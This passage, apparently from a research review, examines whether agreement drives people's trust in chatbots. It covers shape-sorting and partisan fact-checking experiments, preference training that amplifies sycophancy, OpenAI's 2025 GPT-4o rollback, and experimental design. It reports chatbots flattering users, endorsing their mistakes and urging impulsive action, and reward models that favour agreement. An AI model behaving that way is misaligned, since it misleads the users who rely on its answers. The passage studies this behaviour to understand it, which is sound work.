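Jaquiery and Yeung's advisors agreed or disagreed with people about the same questions they gave advice on, so their agreement could be some evidence of accuracy. But a chatbot's politics are very weak evidence of whether it can fix a spreadsheet. If a user has seen how often two chatbots get spreadsheets wrong, and still trusts the worse one more because it shares her politics, her trust is hard to defend as a reasonable inference.

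### Political agreement and a shape-sorting task

The most direct test of this question did not involve chatbots. Marks, Copland and colleagues (*Epistemic spillovers*, 2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule determined which shapes were blaps, and participants got about half of them right. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics.

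After each answer, participants saw how one of four partners had answered. On the shapes, they also learned whether they and the partner had been right. Participants believed the partners were people who had done the task earlier, but all four were computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one partner answered correctly on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%.

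Participants rated each partner's skill with the shapes from 0 to 100. They then sorted 120 more shapes, expecting a bonus for doing well. For each shape, they chose which of two partners' answers to see. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each of the four partners 25% of the time. The table gives the results of the first experiment, with 97 people, and of a repeat with 101.

| Partner | Skill rating, first | Skill rating, repeat | Share of choices, first | Share of choices, repeat |
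|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Opposed, accurate | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Opposed, guessing | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

In the first experiment, people more often chose the like-minded partner who was guessing than the accurate partner who disagreed with them about politics. The difference was in the same direction in the repeat experiment but was not statistically significant. In both experiments, people rated the like-minded guesser as more skilled.

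Political agreement raised the skill ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. The comparison slightly favors agreement, because the partners differed by 60 percentage points in political agreement and by only 30 in accuracy. Even so, political agreement should have had almost no effect on these ratings. Participants saw each partner sort 20 shapes, and 16 correct answers are about 47 times as likely from a partner with 80% accuracy as from one who is guessing. Anyone who had kept count would have had good reason to drop an initial expectation, however reasonable, that like-minded people are smarter in general.

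Most people probably did not keep count. They had to follow four partners, each represented by a photograph of an animal, and may have relied on a general impression. The procedure also drew attention to similarity by asking participants 12 questions about which partners were more like them just before the skill ratings. Only those who got at least 11 right continued, which removed 37% of people from the first experiment and 46% from the repeat. Those who remained had clearly noticed whose politics matched theirs, and the effect may be weaker in everyone else.

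Accuracy mattered more once people had chosen whom to hear from. In the first experiment, when a partner disagreed with them about a shape, people switched to the partner's answer 57% of the time if the partner shared their views but was guessing, and 58% of the time if the partner held opposing views but was accurate. They switched only 42% of the time if the partner held opposing views and was guessing.

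No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with chatbots. The closest is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which examines whether people carry their expectations about an AI system's accuracy from one task to another. It cites work in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Neither involved political agreement. Eder and colleagues' participants did rate a chatbot as more competent when it shared their opinion, so a similar spillover is plausible, but they had no record of right and wrong answers to compare with that impression.

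### A chatbot that repeats the user's guess

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment on questions with known answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half of the 100 participants used the standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Participants gave a first answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. On the second and third questions, they could skip the chatbot.

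Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. The second figure may be too high, because the sycophantic chatbot repeated people's first answers. Anyone who consulted it and then kept their first answer counted as having followed it.

Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Stated trust rose among users of the standard version and fell among users of the sycophantic one, though no item in the sycophantic group changed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

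Experiments on opinions, by contrast, usually find that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. This is probably because users need different things in the two cases. Someone who asks about Napoleon wants a fact she doesn't have, so a chatbot that repeats her guess doesn't help her. A chatbot that agrees with her about taxes can at least give her new arguments.

People may have lost trust because the chatbot was wrong or because it agreed too readily. To separate these explanations, Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after every question. In the sycophantic group, stated trust fell significantly only among those who saw the correct answers. Carro nevertheless concludes that sycophancy lowered trust whether or not people could check the answers.

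Users' behavior gives that conclusion some support. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot who never saw the correct answers, 16 kept consulting and following it. If this group had 25 members, that is 64%, far below the 94% for the standard version. Of those 16, 15 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 of them blamed its tendency to agree. The questionnaire could easily have missed a moderate fall in trust in such a small group.

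The agreement was also obvious. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and some participants attributed it to the instructions they had been told to type in. Carro rejected another 70 participants, 41% of the total, some because their sycophantic chatbot had prioritized accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a chatbot that obviously agrees with them in a quiz. A chatbot that agrees less obviously could keep more of their trust.

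### Bad advice that novices didn't notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a less obvious kind of agreement. They asked 24 undergraduates with basic training in machine learning to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, and had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

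Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before every reply, a separate model identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to support those beliefs, while the corrective one was not and tended to correct them. The two were similarly accurate on test questions that contained no mistaken belief.

With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and that of a repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not reliably different from no improvement. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often but spent much more of their time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic one.

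The students' ratings hardly reflected this. They gave the two chatbots similar scores for helpfulness, enjoyment and the statement "I can rely on the chatbot". When the researchers asked about differences between the chatbots, only 7 of the 24 students mentioned anything related to agreement. Another 5 had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 had noticed no difference.

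Half of the students described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. They may have caught those cases more easily because a chatbot that changes its answer contradicts itself openly. The sycophantic chatbot in the experiment wrote code for a student's mistaken idea, which looked like progress.

Participants could also see how well their programs were performing, and they reported more improvement with the corrective chatbot. But they didn't conclude that the other chatbot had given them bad advice. One student who did worse with it blamed their own uninformed questions. A poor result can have many causes, so it is much weaker feedback than learning that a particular answer was wrong.

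The corrective chatbot could even lose trust by being right. It correctly told one student that the program was fitting its training data too closely. The student ignored the advice, still believed the chatbot was mistaken, and rated its reliability low.

With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful than the ordinary one, so a larger version of this study might also have found a difference.

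A chatbot instructed to be sycophantic doesn't always leave people worse informed. In the trials reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people formed much the same beliefs whether they used a standard chatbot or one instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. Bo and colleagues' chatbot was an extreme case because it received a list of the student's errors and endorsed them.

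### Fact-checkers of the left and right

The previous two experiments did not involve politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied 705 Americans who checked political headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The chatbots searched different news sources, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News, and were instructed to reflect the matching ideology. In the first study, each of the 412 participants used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people chose one, and most liberals and conservatives chose the chatbot that matched their own ideology.

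Participants rated their trust in eight headlines, four true and four false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot, which began by calling the headline true, false or unverifiable, and rated their trust in the headline again. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust.

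| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot called a true headline false, people followed its verdict about as much as they followed correct ones. They were more resistant when a chatbot called a false headline true, but their trust in it still rose.

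The chatbot's politics made little difference to participants' trust in headlines. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but He and colleagues call the effect negligible. Political distance from the chatbot had a clear effect only when the chatbot correctly labelled a true headline that was itself far from the participant's politics. For example, when a chatbot correctly labels a headline that favours Democrats as true, a conservative's trust in the headline rises less if she sees the chatbot as far to her left than if she sees it as more moderate.

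That could be a sensible reaction, because a left-wing source's confirmation of good news for the left is weaker evidence than confirmation from someone with no stake in it. The effect did not appear for false headlines. It was also absent in the second study, perhaps because most participants had chosen a chatbot close to their own views.

These ratings measure trust in the headlines, so they are closer to a measure of reliance on the chatbot than of trust in it. A participant may have thought the chatbot was biased and still accepted its verdict because it cited three sources. Both chatbots also had to cite established fact-checkers where possible, which made them more alike than two partisan chatbots might otherwise be. The main analysis does not cover whether people follow a wrong verdict more readily when it comes from their own side, which is the most important comparison for this question.

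An explicit warning about bias seems to have more effect than a political leaning people work out for themselves. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a strong message that a chatbot was politically biased lowered its rated persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10.

People's existing opinions can also affect how they judge a fact-checker. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed people a false claim that falling gun ownership had reduced violent crime in Kentucky. An automated fact-checker then corrected the claim, which suited supporters of gun control. In one of the two studies, the researchers told some participants that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. Participants' prior views on guns had a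 greater effect on their belief in the claim and their ratings of the system's reliability when the stated accuracy was 67%.

Even a careful reasoner would show some of this apparent bias, because prior opinions should count for more when a source is less accurate. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, another thinks it is 20% likely, and a fact-checker calls it false. If the fact-checker is right 67% of the time, the first person should now think the claim is 66% likely to be true and the second 11%, so they remain far apart. If it is right 97% of the time, those figures should be 11% and 1%. The experiment also suggests that giving people credible figures on a system's accuracy would reduce how much their opinions affect how reliable it seems.

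### What changes when people learn who was right

Users rarely have such figures and must judge a chatbot from their own experience with it. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how well people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

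Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many accepted the AI assistant's answer to the last question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
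| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

When people received feedback, they followed an assistant with a good record much more than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse assistant.

The third experiment provides the best evidence on feedback because the researchers randomly decided who received it. Its last question was also the hardest test of the assistant's influence. The researchers picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. Even so, 67% of people gave up their correct answer. They had learned from the feedback that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to be misled when it was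 wrong.

Jones and colleagues' figures suggest that trust in chatbots can grow, although the researchers conclude that it starts high and is lost rather than gained. After four conversations with an assistant that was always right, 67% of people who had received feedback followed the assistant, compared with 38% of those who had received none.

Participants' opinions of the assistant depended slightly more on its accuracy than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one. They rated the reliability of the always-right assistant at 4.5 out of 7 and the always-wrong one at 3.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the last question, they followed both assistants equally.

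The researchers deliberately kept agreement constant, so none of this shows an effect of agreement. Whatever its accuracy, the assistant took the participant's side in two of the first four conversations and the opposite side in the other two. The results show only that people are poor at judging a chatbot's accuracy when nobody tells them who was right. Jones and colleagues leave trust in systems that agree with people on subjective questions for future research.

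The study's design may also make people look worse at judging a chatbot's accuracy than they usually are. Outside the laboratory, users can get some idea of how accurate a chatbot is by asking about subjects they know well. In the study, participants got only about half of the 30 questions right, and the researchers chose the first four so that each person had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. Participants therefore could not tell which assistant was accurate by checking whether it agreed with their own answers.

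Of the behaviors the researchers examined, flattery is the closest to agreement. When the assistant disagreed with a participant but flattered them in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about two and a half times as high. However, the assistant chose when to flatter, and may have done so more with people who already seemed persuadable. An experiment would have to assign flattery at random to show that it makes the assistant more persuasive.

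The fourth experiment compared the AI assistant with human advisors, other participants who argued for an assigned answer. The AI was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one. The record made little difference for the humans, who persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. Part of the reason may be that the humans often explained correct answers badly. If people do give more weight to a machine's record than to a person's, accuracy would matter more in a chatbot version of the shape-sorting experiment than it did with supposedly human partners.

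Even so, feedback may not remove the influence of shared opinions. In the study by Marks and colleagues, participants learned after every shape in the first part of the task who had been right, but they still overrated the partners who shared their politics.

People also get no such feedback on many of the questions where they care about agreement. Jones and colleagues point out that advice on money, diet or careers may take a long time to prove right or wrong, and that some political and personal questions are never settled. A user who asks a chatbot how much a tax on the rich would raise may wait years for the figures, and by then she is unlikely to remember the chatbot's answer.

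## Do ratings of objectivity, bias and answer quality also depend on agreement?

To try to avoid the problem, researchers could ask participants to rate how objective or biased a chatbot was, or to pick the better of two answers, instead of asking about trust. These questions are narrower, but people's responses may still depend on whether the chatbot agrees with them.

### A chatbot on one's own side can seem objective

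*Artificial Ideologies*, a 2026 conference presentation, reports two experiments on this question. Only the abstract is available, and it does not give the wording of the questions or the size of the effects.

In the first experiment, some of the 483 participants used an AI assistant that shared their views on politics, race or gender, and others used one presented as neutral. People found the like-minded assistant significantly more objective. If "objective" means taking no side, the neutral assistant should have scored higher. Participants may have used the word to mean "correct", and an assistant that shares someone's views will usually seem correct to them.

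Perceived objectivity also accounted for the link between shared views and willingness to let the assistant make decisions. Once the analysis included objectivity, shared views made no further difference. As with Sun and Wang's mediation analysis, the result doesn't show whether people saw the assistant as objective before they became willing to let it decide.

In the second experiment, 636 people voted on a zoning measure after the assistant argued against their position. Its recommendation influenced liberals but not conservatives. The abstract doesn't report whether a like-minded assistant swayed liberals more than a neutral one did.

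Ratings of bias also depended on agreement in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments by Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 people. Participants had a short discussion with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some chatbots had instructions to affirm the participant's view and others to question it. Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

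But the agreeing chatbots were also one-sided. The third experiment compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. A one-sided selection of facts was the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that presents only the facts in favour of gun control is biased whatever the user's own view. Participants noticed such bias only when it went against their views, so a researcher who relied on their ratings would have approved an agreeing chatbot that left out the opposing evidence.

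### Seven questions about the same answer

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four divisive issues each, such as abortion or gun control. Participants then read one short AI answer on each issue and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "I can trust this AI".

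Some answers were a model's default responses. For others, the researchers had GPT-5.4 argue for one side or give each side a paragraph of equal length. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | People on the conservative side of the issue | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
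| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both sides rated the same texts, so the quality of the writing can't explain why each preferred its own argument. People approved of an argument for their side 0.27 points more than one for the other side, or 27% of the scale, compared with the 12% gap in trust between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots in the British experiment. The two studies measured different outcomes, approval and trust, and also used different topics. Stray and colleagues chose issues on which Americans are most divided, while Eder and colleagues chose ones with only moderate disagreement.

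Disagreement again affected ratings more than agreement did. Participants rated an argument for their own side 0.06 points higher than the balanced answer, and an argument for the other side 0.21 points lower.

Ratings on all seven statements rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure one underlying attitude, and cite earlier research in which people's ratings of a news source's accuracy, fairness and completeness also moved together. If they are right, asking about fairness instead of trust would change the results little. But the ratings would also be correlated if some answers really were fairer, clearer and more reliable than others.

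When people read a balanced answer instead of an argument for their own side, their approval was up to 10% lower on average, but their fairness ratings were at most 2% lower. Asking about fairness therefore removed most of the advantage that a one-sided answer gets from agreeing with the reader. Disagreement still lowered fairness ratings, as each side rated its own arguments as fairer than its opponents'.

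A question's wording can also make the rating depend on agreement. One of the seven statements was "This AI response is biased against my view". An opponent of abortion could correctly say this about an argument for abortion rights, even if she thought the argument was honest. To ask only about bias, a researcher would have to leave out "my view".

The averages also don't show the large differences between issues. On abortion, participants on the conservative side approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the argument for their own side. One participant disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

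### Democrats who see a left-wing slant

Some ratings reflect more than agreement. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements of political slant from 10,007 Americans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the judgements came from head-to-head comparisons of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, with the models' names withheld.

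Comparing two answers to the same question reduces the effect of people's general attitudes. A Republican who thinks all AI leans left can still say which of two answers leans further left. Hiding the models' names keeps people from judging a model by its owner. This probably mattered for Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Its models were rated as having the second-strongest left-wing slant, after OpenAI's.

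*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

Democrats often recognised that left-leaning answers favoured their own side, so disagreement isn't the only reason people call an answer slanted. When both parties report a slant in the same direction, the direction is therefore better evidence about the answers than the size, which depends on who is judging.

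These Democrats noticed a slant toward their own side, but Rathje and colleagues' participants did not. One possible reason is that "Which way does this lean?" is a less critical question than "Is this biased?", so people can answer it honestly about an answer they like. Another is that Rathje and colleagues' participants had just been talking with a chatbot that affirmed them, while the people judging slant were reading answers to somebody else's question. No experiment has compared these explanations.

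Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that their judgement is right. When asked whether to abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said yes without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People reasonably saw that answer as left-leaning, because it left out considerations that the other side cares about. But on a factual question, both parties could see a slant in an accurate answer. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not always be factually correct.

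The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. A Google model, for example, then gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty. People saw less slant in the neutral answers, considered them better, trusted them more and were more interested in using the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. For them, a neutral answer was also closer to their own views than the usual left-leaning one, so agreement could explain some of the improvement in their ratings.

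Democrats are a better test, because they agree less with a neutral answer than with a left-leaning one. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings from late summer 2025. Democrats and Republicans each rated the quality of answers that leaned their way higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

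This seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues' finding that participants approved most of arguments for their own side. Stray and colleagues decided each answer's stance in advance, whereas Hall sorted answers by how slanted people had found them. People may call an answer unslanted because they think it is good. Hall also compared people by party, which is an imprecise guide to their opinions. Most of Stray and colleagues' participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on the issues they were asked about. Their study therefore gives stronger evidence that agreement affects approval, though both studies found that balanced answers did well with every group.

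### When people think a chatbot favours the other party

Perceived bias can also reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in three rounds of conversation.

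Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw no warning, and another read that AI systems may have biases despite efforts to remove them. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these two groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

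Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one with the photograph, which is 28% less than with no warning. With no warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't lost interest in the conversation.

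ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the difference must have begun with the warnings. The warnings also left people further from the economists' view. By contrast, the sycophancy labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested slightly lowered trust but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

The general warning about bias made almost no difference. People may therefore object more to bias against their own side than to bias in general. Confirming this would have required a fifth group who read that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

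### How approval ratings shape a chatbot

Companies also use ratings to decide how their chatbots should behave. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In the next stage, called preference training, people compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

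If people choose answers partly because those answers agree with them, answers that agree will score higher. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large change in a model's behaviour.

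Suppose people choose an answer that endorses a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all endorsing answers get one score and all corrections another, their equations give:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × 1.5^β

Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores. A chatbot that endorsed the mistake 30% of the time before training would do so 39% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with β = 5. If people had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would have reduced endorsement from 30% to 5%.

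Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

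People may choose the agreeing answer because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the second problem is worst when people rate answers to their own messages. ChatGPT users do this when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which such ratings seem to have done damage. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

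Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward. OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, before the release some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But good user ratings in A/B tests, which compare how different versions do with different users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. These ratings measured approval rather than trust, but approval can also favour the less reliable chatbot, as it did in the experiment by Naveed and Fain.

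This is OpenAI's own diagnosis and is not based on an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. It is plausible, however, because Shapira and colleagues describe the same mechanism.

### Do raters still reward agreement?

More recent evidence suggests that these ratings do depend on agreement, but only modestly and not in every case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of human choices between answers. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table compares the preferred answers with the alternatives.

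| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

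The ratings may therefore depend heavily on who gives them and what those people were asked to do. The comparison is rough because the three collections also contain different messages. The answers in Chatbot Arena usually came from two different models, so they differed in many ways besides agreement.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. When users stated an opinion, the models sided with them 71–72% of the time after learning only to predict text, and 80–92% of the time after learning to imitate example answers. Preference training, the next stage, raised sycophancy scores in four of nine cases (three tests on each model), by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

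Better ratings alone would therefore not have made these models objective. However, the models are small, and the results do not show what thumbs ratings did to GPT-4o. They are also compatible with the results of Shapira and colleagues, whose mathematics predicts an increase only where the ratings favour agreement.

Developers can have an AI judge score the answers instead of people. An AI judge has no personal stake in the user's opinion, but it can still reward agreement if its instructions treat being supportive as part of a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and values picked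 at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

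## How can a study separate the effect of agreement from that of accuracy?

Suppose a company tests two chatbot personas that get their facts right equally often. One supports higher taxes on the rich and the other opposes them. Users give an average trust rating of 3 out of 5 to a persona they disagree with and 3.6 to one they agree with, so agreement adds 0.6 points. If 70% of the test users support higher taxes on the rich, the pro-tax persona averages 3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 3.42, and the anti-tax persona averages 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.18.

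| Share of users who support the tax | Pro-tax persona | Anti-tax persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.42 | 3.18 | +0.24 |
| 50% | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 3.18 | 3.42 | −0.24 |

The company's choice of persona would depend on whom it recruited. In the evenly split sample, each side rates the persona that shares its view 0.6 points higher, but the two preferences cancel out, so the company might conclude that agreement makes no difference to trust. To find the effect of agreement, researchers have to know each user's view and compare the ratings within each side.

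### Assigning the stance and measuring the opinion first

Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's stance, such as for or against a tax, but they can't assign the user's opinion. Random assignment makes the people who talk with the pro-tax chatbot similar, on average, to those who talk with the anti-tax one. If supporters of the tax trust the pro-tax chatbot more than the anti-tax one, the cause must be either its stance or chance. But supporters and opponents may differ in many ways besides their views on the tax, so a difference in trust between these two groups may not come from those views.

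In the next example, supporters of the tax give every chatbot a rating 0.4 points higher than opponents do, and everyone gives the pro-tax chatbot an extra 0.2 points because it argues better. Agreement still adds 0.6 points on top of these differences.

| User | Pro-tax chatbot | Anti-tax chatbot | Pro-tax lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the tax | 4.2 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Opposes the tax | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

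The two leads differ by 1.2 points. This difference is the interaction of stance with opinion, meaning how much the effect of the chatbot's stance depends on the user's opinion. It includes the effect of agreement twice, once for each side, so halving it gives the correct effect, 0.6 points. The supporters' general trust and the chatbot's better arguments both cancel out. The opposite slopes that Eder and colleagues found are an interaction of this kind.

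Some differences between the sides don't cancel out. If the pro-tax chatbot uses statistics and the anti-tax one uses personal stories, and supporters of the tax prefer statistics, the interaction will partly measure that preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by covering several issues and assigning the chatbot's stance separately for each. The same person will then agree with the chatbot on some issues and disagree on others.

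Asking for users' opinions only after the conversation can also make agreement seem to raise trust when it doesn't. Suppose that agreement has no effect, and that 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a tax talk with a chatbot that argues for it. In each group, 20 people trust chatbots easily and rate it 4.5, while the other 80 rate it 3, so both groups average 3.3. But the chatbot also persuades the 20 trusting opponents to support the tax. Researchers who ask about the tax only afterwards will count 120 supporters, with an average rating of 3.5, and 80 opponents, with an average of 3, and may mistake the half-point difference for an effect of agreement.

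Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results in this way, by grouping people or adjusting for differences using something the experiment may have changed. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but someone who has just stated her view on a tax may pay more attention to whether the chatbot shares it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. One compromise is to ask about the tax in an earlier survey, among questions on other subjects.

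Researchers can also undo the benefits of random assignment by excluding participants after it. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, gives the example of attention checks, which are simple questions that catch people who aren't reading carefully. If a disagreeing chatbot makes impatient people stop reading, a check after the conversation will remove more of them from that group than from the other, and the two groups will no longer be alike. A check before assignment avoids this.

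Researchers should keep conversations in which the chatbot drifted from its assigned stance, at least in the main analysis. The chatbot may have drifted because the user argued hard, so dropping those conversations could remove the most argumentative people from one group.

Random assignment can't fully separate agreement from correctness on factual questions. Suppose users are right about 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that is always right will agree with them 70% of the time, and one that is always wrong will agree 30% of the time. If users respond only to agreement, and each chatbot's rating rises in proportion to how often it agrees, the ratings will be 3.42 and 3.18, as in the tax example. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence that users had noticed which chatbot was accurate.

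### Agreement as a confounder and as a mediator

To separate the two effects, researchers could compare only users whose chatbot agreed with them, or adjust for agreement statistically, but whether they should depends on how the agreement came about.

In a survey of people who chose their own chatbot, agreement can be a confounder. Suppose that 80% of one chatbot's users share its politics, because that is why they chose it. A rival came installed on people's phones, and only half of its users share its politics. With the same 0.6-point effect, users who agree with their chatbot give either one 3.6, and users who disagree give either one 3. The first chatbot then averages 3.48 and the second 3.30, although the first isn't any better. The gap disappears when users who agree are compared separately from users who disagree, so the study should adjust for agreement.

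Suppose that a company randomly assigns people to a sycophantic or an objective persona. The sycophantic persona agrees with 90% of its users and the objective one with 50%. The sycophantic persona's warmer tone adds another 0.1 points to the trust rating. Agreement is now a mediator, because the persona affects how often the chatbot agrees, and agreement raises trust.

| Comparison | Sycophantic | Objective | Difference |
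|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 3.64 | 3.30 | 0.34 |
| Only users the chatbot agreed with | 3.70 | 3.60 | 0.10 |

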